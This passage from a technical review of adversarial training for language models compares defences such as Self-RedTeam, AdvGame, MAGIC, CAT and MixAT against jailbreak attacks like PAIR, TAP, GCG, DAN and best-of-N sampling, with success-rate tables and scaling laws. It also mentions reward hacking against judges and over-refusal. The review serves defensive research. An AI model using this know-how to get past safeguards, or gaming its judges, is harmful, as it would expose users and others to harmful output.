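| Seeds | Plain requests from WildJailbreak | Plain requests from WildJailbreak |
| Faithfulness to the seed | Reward for keeping its label | Prompts that change its meaning never win |
| Readable text | KL penalty | KL penalty |
| Turns | One prompt, one reply | One prompt, one reply |
| Attacker | The defender itself, 3 to 14 billion parameters | A separate model, 7 or 8 billion parameters |

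Unlike PAIR and TAP, neither attacker can read a reply and try again. Both learn what works only through weight updates during training.

Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that limiting the attacker to one turn matters. They used PAIR and X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns. On Qwen models of three sizes, Self-RedTeam lowered PAIR's success rate by 39 to 51%, but X-Teaming's by only 9 to 30%. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, X-Teaming still succeeded on 80% of requests, down from 88%. The number of turns may not be the only reason for the difference, because X-Teaming also used strong models, with GPT-4o planning the attacks and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen carrying them out.

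In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the attacker's size by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as a defender against either a 7- or a 14-billion-parameter attacker. WildJailbreak's jailbreaks succeeded 31.7% of the time against the defender trained with the smaller attacker and 21.2% of the time against the one trained with the larger. The success rate of DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people wrote to make chatbots adopt a persona without rules, changed little (25.7% and 24.0%), which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest may be due to the attacker's narrow range of tactics. The defender trained with the larger attacker was also more cautious, answering 88.8% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 95.6% for the other defender.

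A model also needs training to attack well. Given one turn, a Llama 3.1 8B model with its refusals removed succeeded against GPT-4.1 on only 14.0% of HarmBench requests. A Qwen model of similar size that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to attack GPT-4.1 succeeded on 69.5%.

### Attacks from outside the training game

Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against the trained models, using HarmBench's test requests. They also tested AdvGame's own attacker, giving it ten attempts per request. The table gives success rates in percent.

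| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

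AdvGame protects best against the attacks that most resemble its training attacker. On Qwen, it lowered PAIR's success rate by 84% and TAP's by 80%, but GCG's by only 59%. On Llama, the reductions were 79%, 74% and 43%. The reductions for GCG are still substantial, given that AdvGame's attacker would almost never write anything like a GCG suffix.

Self-RedTeam on Qwen shows the opposite pattern. Its attacker also writes readable text, but PAIR's and TAP's success rates fell by only 17%, while GCG's fell by 62%. *MAGIC* reports a similar pattern for Self-RedTeam on the same model, with reductions of 28% for PAIR, 37% for TAP and 49% for GCG. MAGIC's own defender, also trained on readable rewrites, lowered PAIR's success rate by 43% and GCG's by 74%. Training on readable attacks therefore does not guarantee that a model will resist them better than unreadable ones.

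The faithfulness checks may explain part of the difference between AdvGame's and Self-RedTeam's protection against PAIR, which disguises requests. AdvGame's judge compares each prompt with its seed, so a good disguise can pass. Self-RedTeam penalises rewrites that WildGuard no longer recognises as harmful, so its defender may have been trained on fewer good disguises. But MAGIC doesn't penalise its attacker this way, so its weaker protection against PAIR must have another cause.

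The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The three teams all tested PAIR against Self-RedTeam's version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but they used different judges or attack software. Their estimates of the reduction range from 17% to 39%. Liu and colleagues found the largest, a fall from 30.5% to 18.5%.

AdvGame's protection also varies with the base model. It lowered DAN's success rate from 36.3% to 10.3% on Qwen, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on Llama. Three other defences for the closely related Llama 3 8B kept DAN's success rate at 1% or less. One of them trains the model on continuous attacks, which alter its internal activations instead of its text. The resulting model answered nearly as many harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks as AdvGame's Llama did (68% against 70%), but scored 15% on a reasoning test, compared with 72% for AdvGame's model.

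The original Llama had answered 99% of those harmless prompts, so AdvGame made it much less useful on them. Qwen's rate fell only from 100% to 94%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's larger drop to its weak attacker. Harmless prompts that look dangerous enough to provoke a refusal are hard to write, and a weak attacker writes too few of them to teach the defender to answer them. Training against an unrealistically weak attacker can therefore make a model refuse too many harmless prompts, as well as leave it too easy to fool.

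### One model or two

Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly because a second one would roughly double the memory required. They also argue that a model attacking itself will find and correct its own weaknesses, whereas an outside attacker might cause it to overfit to that attacker's attack patterns.

Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also expect shared weights to make the attacks less varied and the attacker more likely to refuse its task. *MAGIC* likewise argues for separate models, because opposite goals push the same weights in conflicting directions. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger version of the two-sided design that trains an attacker and diverse defenders at the same time.

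In samples from three Self-RedTeam checkpoints, the attacker refused 25.3% of rewriting tasks when the model was Llama 3.1 8B, but at most 0.11% with any of the Qwen models. Starting from a Llama with its refusals removed reduced the rate to 7.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, and note that the defender became more robust anyway. Refusals still weaken the training attacker, because a refused task gives the defender no attack to practise on.

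The closest to a direct comparison with Self-RedTeam is a variant of AdvGame that uses numerical scores and a similar reinforcement-learning algorithm but keeps the attacker and defender as separate models. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded 15.0% of the time against this variant and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam, while GCG succeeded 32.9% of the time against the variant and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. On Llama, the variant was more robust to all three attacks, with success rates below 10%, but it answered 45.6% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts, compared with 72.8% for Self-RedTeam.

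The variant also has a different judge and is not zero-sum, so its results cannot isolate the effect of separating the models. MAGIC's safety rewards, like Self-RedTeam's, are zero-sum. In its HarmBench comparison, MAGIC's defender outperformed Self-RedTeam's against all five automated attacks. But MAGIC first trained its attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, which could also account for the advantage.

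### Training the attacker or freezing it

Both methods assume that the attacker should keep improving. Paulus and colleagues tested this on Qwen by training the attacker only to produce the correct format, with no reward for successful jailbreaks. In another test, they replaced the side-by-side judge with one that scores each text separately. In a third, they removed the moving average of each model's weights, which AdvGame uses to generate text during training. The table gives success rates in percent on fixed sets of prompts.

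| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores texts separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and made almost no difference on HarmBench. The judge and the averaging mattered more on all three sets. Since the prompts were fixed, the comparison does not measure how much training the attacker helps against attacks such as PAIR, which adapt to the defender.

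The judge may matter so much because both models learn to exploit its mistakes. With separate scoring, training rewards looked better but the finished defender was worse. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on the unmodified seeds. When both methods included ordinary question-and-answer training, WildJailbreak's jailbreaks succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 37.2% of the time with self-play and 50.5% without it. On DAN, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.6% with self-play and 10.4% without it. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, self-play again helped on WildJailbreak (48.9% with it, 56.6% without) but not on DAN or HarmBench's ready-made attacks. The clearest gains came on a test closely related to the training data,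 since WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds.

In *MAGIC*, freezing the attacker after its initial training made the defender look safer. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded 12.7% of the time against this defender and 19.8% of the time against the defender from the full method, in which the attacker keeps adapting. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% for the full method. In this experiment, the adapting attacker mainly kept the defender from refusing too much.

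## Search budget

An attacker gets better at finding attacks as it trains, but even without learning anything, it will find more if it makes more attempts. A defender trained or tested against an attacker that stops searching early may therefore look much safer than it is.

During training, the search budget includes the number of optimisation steps the simulated attacker takes before the defender learns from the result. After deployment, it includes the number of attempts an attacker makes at each request. A GCG step takes far more computing power than sending one prompt, because it runs the target on hundreds of candidate suffixes. A more capable attacker gets more out of each attempt, and a longer input gives it more text to work with.

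Search budgets during training tend to be small because the developer has to run new searches throughout. R2D2's training attacker updated each stored string for about 110 GCG steps in total while the model kept changing, whereas a standard attack runs 500 steps against a fixed model.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

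$$P(N)=1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 92% after 250. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 will therefore usually fail against an attacker who can try 250 times.

Real curves differ from this one, mainly because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success on one request in ten and no chance on the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds on only 10% of the requests after 100 attempts on each, and still only 10% after 250.

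Attempts may also be too alike to count separately. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts differ only if something random varies between them, either in how the attacker encodes the request or in how the target or its defences respond. Without that variation, 250 attempts are equivalent to one. As a check, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by N.

Learning helps the attacker do better than the formula predicts. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested attackers that use past results to choose which known jailbreak to try next. When limited to the ten weakest jailbreaks, they succeeded about 50% of the time on average across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for an attacker that chose at random.

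### How success grows with the number of attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) reports the best-known measurements. The attack randomly changes characters in a harmful request, such as by swapping letters or changing capitals, and sends altered versions until one works. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plain request sent once succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If all requests had been equally hard, a 41% success rate within 100 attempts would have meant more than 99% within 1,000.

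The random changes helped because they made the attempts more varied. After 500 attempts on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for sending the same text 500 times.

Hughes and colleagues found that the curves roughly follow a power law, and used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from the varying difficulty of requests. They assumed that each request has its own fixed success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, this gives

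$$\text{ASR}(N)\approx 1-C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where C is a constant and α depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. The more of these there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the attacker makes progress. Ten times as many attempts divide the share of requests that still resist by 10 to the power α. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resisting share fell from 59% to 22% between 100 and 10,000 attempts, so each tenfold increase divided it by only about 1.6.

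Under the same model, small tests underestimate persistent attackers. A tester might measure each request's success rate over 100 attempts and put it into the repeated-attempts formula. But a request that succeeds once in 500 attempts will probably show no success in the first 100, so the tester records a probability of zero, even though at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed 86% of the time. Across twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, this simple method's estimates of the success rate after 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points. The method of Feng and colleagues, using the same 100 attempts per request, was off by 1.7.

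The strongest attack at one search budget may not be the strongest at another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random character changes on the first attempt. By the fifteenth attempt the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, while the trained model had succeeded on 75%. A developer who picks a training attacker by its success on one attempt could easily pick one that is weaker over many attempts.

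Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*. He assumes that the logarithm of a request's success probability follows a bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard requests than the beta distribution. Under this assumption, the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts, so a power law fitted to a small test predicts too little success at large budgets. The errors in the earlier work were mostly underestimates too. Nine of the twelve predictions by Feng and colleagues were too low, and Hughes and colleagues consistently underestimated success on the models that were easiest to break.

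Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to faster, exponential growth at very large budgets. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the benchmarks. Once only a few hard requests remain, the curve follows their individual probabilities. The model predicted results at 10,000 attempts from at most 100 attempts, but the tests covered only five open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests added random noise to the language model's numerical inputs, which the user of a hosted chatbot cannot do.

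None of these laws describes attacks that revise their prompts after each failure. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran the tree-search attack TAP against three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Against both Fable models, slightly more than half of the successes came at the first step, and the third step added little.

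Franco concludes that deeper searching brings diminishing returns. Returns would decline somewhat even if the attacker never ran out of ideas, because attacks succeed on the easiest requests first. The search was only three steps deep, so it cannot show what hundreds of restarts would achieve.

### Weak search during training

Early research on image classifiers showed that a model can remain vulnerable if the attacker used in training searches too little. The attack that needs the least compute calculates the gradient once and takes a single large step to the edge of the allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues found that training on such attacks could leave a classifier almost defenceless against projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps within the same limits. The training attacker had the right strategy set, so the failure was due entirely to search error.

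The classifier had learned a loss surface on which one large step from the original image landed somewhere harmless, so the search missed damaging changes that remained nearby. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against multi-step attacks can collapse to near zero over a short stretch of training while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high. A developer who watches only the training attacker's success rate will not notice it. Starting the step from a random point helps, as does regularly testing the model against a multi-step attack and stopping training when accuracy against that attack drops.

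A similar test on language models had a milder result. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers against an attacker that appends random tokens, then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. Models trained against GCG itself also resisted a stronger version of GCG, so the training attacker doesn't always need the full budget of the test attacker. But no model size reliably stayed robust when the attack tokens went at the start of the text instead of the end, a failure due to set error rather than search error.

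### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attacks

Input length has the most explicit theory of any part of the search budget. Longer adversarial suffixes make stronger attacks, but searching for them during training takes more memory and time. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the training suffixes need to be.

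They analysed a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that sees example points in its prompt and has to predict the value of a new one. The attacker appends extra examples and may shift each one by a limited amount. Suppose there are m_train of these altered examples in training and m_test in the attack. The researchers proved an upper limit on the trained model's error, and the part of it that depends on the two lengths is proportional to

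$$\frac{m_{\text{test}}^{2}}{m_{\text{train}}^{4}}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{m_{\text{test}}}}{m_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}.$$

The length of training attacks needs to grow only with the square root of the length of the attacks faced later. For example, training on 10 altered examples and facing 100 gives the same upper bound on error as training on 20 and facing 400. The actual error may behave differently from this bound, and the proof assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt.

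Fu and colleagues trained five open language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered attack success by at least 30% at every attack length. Training Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. When GCG was also used for the test attacks, its success rate was strongly correlated with the ratio in the formula on all five models. This supports the general idea but not the square root in particular, since success would probably also correlate with a plain ratio of the two lengths.

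The correlation often disappeared with other suffix attacks, in two cases because training had already cut their success to almost nothing. Longer training suffixes did not steadily improve robustness to PAIR's readable prompts. PAIR's success against Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

### Compute on each side

Developers can respond to stronger attackers by using more compute for adversarial training, but Howe and colleagues found that attackers can keep up with a smaller proportional increase in their own compute. They trained spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters against GCG and measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed.

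On logarithmic axes, the compute needed to attack a message rises with the defender's training compute in a roughly straight line with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would make each attack require only 10 times as much. But the defender trains only once, while an attacker with thousands of messages to disguise must repeat the search for each one, unless one attack works for many of them.

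Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of adversarial training. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers that choose between two labels. The study included one task in which models write answers, but it did not test adversarially trained models on that task.

A defender can also use compute while answering. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that models reliably become more robust when given more compute to reason before replying. The developer pays for this extra reasoning on every request, including harmless ones. If the developer tests a model with long reasoning but releases it with short reasoning, the tests measure a different defender from the one released.

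### The capability gap

An attempt by a skilled attacker is more likely to succeed than one by a clumsy attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured the difference across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They removed the attackers' refusals and ran four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts each. For each pair, they kept the result of the most successful attack.

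They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the typical relation was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]-0.79,$$

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). An attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. One that scores 80% against a target at 60% succeeds on about 71%, and with the scores reversed, on only about 8%. A defender trained against a copy of itself, as in Self-RedTeam, therefore never meets the more capable attackers that later models will make available.

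Panfilov and colleagues also predict that people will become less effective red teamers once models surpass them. They represent a human attacker by a test score of 89.8%, which is crude because a person can learn from one request how to attack the next.

General capability is also an imperfect measure of attacking skill, because Bullwinkel and colleagues showed that training can make a small model a much better attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 2 refuses too often and Llama 3 8B was adversarially trained.

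Franco's more recent results also show that newer models are not always harder to break. TAP succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against its predecessor, Fable 5. Much of the difference arose because Fable 5 more often gave no answer. Among prompts that drew a reply, the success rates were 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5. The attacking model also changed between the two tests, from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen to a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen, so the remaining gap may not come from the targets.

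### Unlimited or priced attackers

Security researchers usually assume an attacker who searches as hard as possible, as Nasr and colleagues did. The minimax formula includes the same assumption, because its inner maximum ignores the effort of finding the worst attack. The main argument for this assumption is that developers do not know how much attackers will spend, and prices fall. Hughes and colleagues paid $9 for a run of 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o, and jailbroke it on half of the requests. Attackers can also share what they find. When the same researchers reused prompts that had worked once, the prompts worked again about 20% of the time, so someone who copies such a prompt needs about five tries on average.

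If an attacker has unlimited attempts, almost all defences look equally bad, because any attack with a nonzero chance of success per attempt will almost certainly succeed eventually, whether that chance is 1% or one in a million. At one cent per attempt, a success would cost $1 on average in the first case and $10,000 in the second, and many attackers would pay only the first.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* for measuring how much computation an attack needs. In their example, one model complies with a harmful request at once and another refuses nine times before complying, yet both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts. The researchers instead counted the arithmetic operations, including those of the attacking model and the judge, that an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests.

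The experiment compared Qwen3 4B with a version given extra safety training through reinforcement learning. The template attack in the table picks at random from eight known disguises. Compute is in trillions of operations per request, and success rates are for ten steps.

| Attack | Original: cost | Original: success | Safety-trained: cost | Safety-trained: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21 | 86% | 25 | 83% |
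| PAIR | 31 | 98% | 45 | 75% |
| GCG | Never reached half | 36% | 189 | 67% |

The extra training somewhat increased the search effort that templates and PAIR required, but it made GCG much more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training attacks, which were all in natural language. An attacker who minimises search effort would still choose templates, so a defender might reasonably accept the new weakness if it faces only such attackers, but not if it faces attackers with unlimited search budgets.

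The study also shows that attacks currently take far too little compute to deter anyone. A GCG run over 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The experiments stopped at ten steps, so they did not measure how much compute it would take to break a model that resists for longer.

Security engineers have also long relied on limits to attackers' resources. Cryptographers accept that enough computing power could break most ciphers, so they choose keys too long for anyone to search in practice. Each extra bit in a key doubles the computation needed to try every key, while adding almost no work for the defender. Adversarial training gave the defender no such advantage in experiments by Howe and colleagues, where the computation the attacker needed rose more slowly than the defender's. For harms so serious that one success would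 be a disaster, it is therefore safer to assume a budget far above what attackers are known to spend. For fraud or spam, where an attacker needs a profit on each success, even a modest rise in the cost of an attack can help.

Companies can make a successful attack harder to find without changing the model, for instance by limiting attempts and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. These measures don't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can run it privately as often as their hardware allows.

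## Continuous perturbations and discrete text

Each search takes far less compute if the developer lets the training attacker change numbers inside the model instead of the words it reads. But real attackers can only send text, so their strategy set differs from the training attacker's.

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Zephyr 7B has about 32,000 tokens, and each embedding contains 4,096 numbers. The model converts text into a sequence of embeddings, and each layer of the network turns that sequence into new vectors, called activations. Someone typing a prompt can choose from only those 32,000 embeddings at each position, but that still allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes. The gradient gives the direction to move an embedding to make a harmful reply more likely. Each GCG step is slow because there is rarely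 a token nearby in that direction, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of jumping to a distant one.

An attacker that edits embeddings directly adjusts every number at every position at once by taking a small step along the gradient. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, estimated that training Zephyr this way costs about $20 and takes under seven hours on two graphics processors. They estimated that R2D2's training against GCG costs about $192 and takes 16 hours on eight processors.

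### The continuous inner problem

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues developed this approach for language models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). In their continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attacker receives a harmful request x and a harmful reply ŷ, and solves

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big).$$

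E(x) is the sequence of embeddings for the request. The perturbation δ adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of token i, and no δᵢ may be longer than ε. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely, using the projected gradient descent that Mądry and colleagues used on images. The defender then minimises

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

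The first term, weighted by α, makes a safe reply more likely than the harmful one on the perturbed request. The second trains the model on ordinary questions and answers, because otherwise it could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also proposed CAPO, which replaces the ordinary data with a preference loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) has the same game structure, but the attacker perturbs activations deeper in the network instead of embeddings. In the best-known version, introduced by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in 2024, the attacker again aims at a fixed harmful reply. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), earlier work of this kind trained on 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 to 200,000 harmless ones.

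### Points without text and text out of reach

Suppose ε is smaller than the distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour. The continuous attacker can then reach infinitely many points, but only the original request is text that someone could type. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, found perturbations that jailbroke models even though rounding each vector to the nearest token gave back the original request exactly. A defender that trains against such points may end up worse off by guarding against attacks it won't face, like the minimax defender in the earlier example when token-string attacks never came.

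The attacker also misses attacks that people use, such as translating a prompt or putting it in the past tense. These rewrites replace many of the tokens and often change the number of tokens. Since E(x) + δ always has as many vectors as x, the attacker cannot add a sentence however large ε is. A larger ε allows more single-token substitutions, but it also adds a far larger region that corresponds to no text. AdvGame restricts its attacker in the opposite way, by penalizing unreadable text.

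An attacker could in principle find a strong perturbation first and then look for the text closest to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tried this with an attack that makes a model reason without finishing. They trained a single embedding to place before a mathematics problem. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 reached its 4,000-token limit on all 50 test problems, compared with 2% without the embedding. When they replaced the embedding with the nearest real token, the attack loss typically returned to its level before training.

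They then tried to make the attack survive the rounding. Adding random noise during training produced embeddings that tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, compared with about 0.02 for the model's own embedding values, but these embeddings still failed after projection. When they projected every 300 steps and resumed the search, the loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not shrink. Other measures of distance didn't help either.

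An attack can still work after projection to discrete text. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) describes embedding attacks on a detector of domain names generated by malware. With the most effective method of rounding to valid names for each attack, the detector missed 98% of the malicious names under one attack and 100% under all the others. Rounding may have weakened the attacks so little because domain names use only a few dozen characters and the attacker only has to flip a yes-or-no label.

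Training on perturbations may still help even if almost none of them correspond to a text. A model that refuses throughout the region around a request may have learned to recognise what is being requested, so it could also refuse some rewordings. Experiments are needed to measure how far this holds.

### Evidence from jailbreaks

Dékány and colleagues compared CAT with training on readable text and with their own combination, MixAT. The readable attacks came from PAP, which rewrites a request using one of 40 strategies of persuasion. MixAT rewrites the request first and then perturbs the embeddings of the result, so its strategy set is

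$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

where R(x) is the set of rewritten requests and x′ + δ is shorthand for perturbing the embeddings of x′. By default, half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the original ones, with perturbations in both cases. A variant called DualAT trains on rewritten requests and perturbed requests in separate batches, without combining the two on one prompt.

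The table gives percentages for Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" is the share of 40 HarmBench requests on which at least one of seven methods, including simply asking, succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
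| Perturbations only (CAT) | 55.0 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rewritten text only | 15.0 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, in separate batches (DualAT) | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Perturbed rewritten text (MixAT) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on perturbations protected well against GCG's suffixes and much less against PAIR's rewriting, and training on rewritten text did the reverse. The contrast was sharper on Llama 3 8B, where CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but TAP's stayed at 47.5% and PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70.0%. One would expect this pattern if small perturbations resemble odd tokens more than a new sentence, although neither GCG's suffixes nor PAIR's prompts lie within the radius ε.

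Combining continuous perturbations and discrete text attacks on one prompt (MixAT) worked somewhat better than alternating between them (DualAT). On Llama, at least one attack succeeded on 25.0% of requests with MixAT and 37.5% with DualAT. On Zephyr, the gap was only three requests out of 40, and MixAT's clearer advantage was that it answered many more harmless requests.

Dékány and colleagues also tested a version that generated all the attacks against the original model before training began. On Llama, the share of requests on which any attack succeeded rose from 25.0% to 52.5%, so the attacks needed to be updated as the defender changed. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training examples improved robustness further, but lengthened training on the same processor from about two hours to 16, which Dékány and colleagues considered too long.

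Attacks rarely succeed against models trained with MixAT, but these models also refuse many harmless requests. On XSTest, Llama answered 98% of the harmless requests before this training and 40% after it, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 99% to 40%. Training on attacks that no real text could produce can't be the only cause, because R2D2, which was trained on real token strings, answered just 34%. But training Zephyr on rewritten text alone hardly reduced the share of requests it answered.

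A defender can also train harder on its existing perturbations. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes WARDEN, which leaves the continuous attacker unchanged and gives more weight to the examples on which the defender does worst. On Mistral 7B, WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT and from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO. The test attacks were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, so the results don't show how well WARDEN performs against PAIR and TAP, where CAT had been weakest. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN had a 0% attack success rate on every attack tested but handled only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions.

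### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training similarly protects against some attacks much better than others. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the harmfulness of a model's replies from 0 to 100. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the targeted version of this training lowered the average score under GCG from 49.9 to 6.9, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 under CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. The model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that border on harmful ones also rose from 5.6% to 21.5%.

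Chen, Wang and colleagues trace the gap to the attacker's fixed target, because an attacker that always aims for one harmful reply tends to push the activations the same way. Their alternative, which has no target reply, adds many different vectors to an early layer, measures how each one shifts a later layer's activations, and chooses the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm of these shifts. The nuclear norm is large when the shifts are strong and different from one another. Some of the resulting vectors made the model answer in code, others in another language or in character.

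Training the model to refuse under all these vectors lowered the CodeChameleon score to 6.3 and the GCG score to 1.3. In a controlled comparison, the 64 most dissimilar vectors protected the model as well as all 512 did, and both sets worked better than a single targeted vector. So a perturbation can stand in for a disguise that looks nothing like the original request, if the two produce the same kind of behaviour. That weakens the argument from distance in embedding space, at least for perturbations inside the network. Hu and colleagues address the same weakness in text by using a generative model to produce more varied prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors, as their method does, explores only a limited region around the model's activations.

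### A theory of why training on embeddings transfers

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how adversarial training on embeddings can protect against attacks on the input. It uses the linear transformer from the work on suffix length, with N example points in the prompt, and adds an embedding matrix W that converts each input into a vector. During training, the attacker may shift each example's embedding by up to ε. In the test, the attacker may shift each of the last M inputs by up to ρ before the model embeds them.

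They proved that the trained model's error under attack is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+\text{a constant},$$

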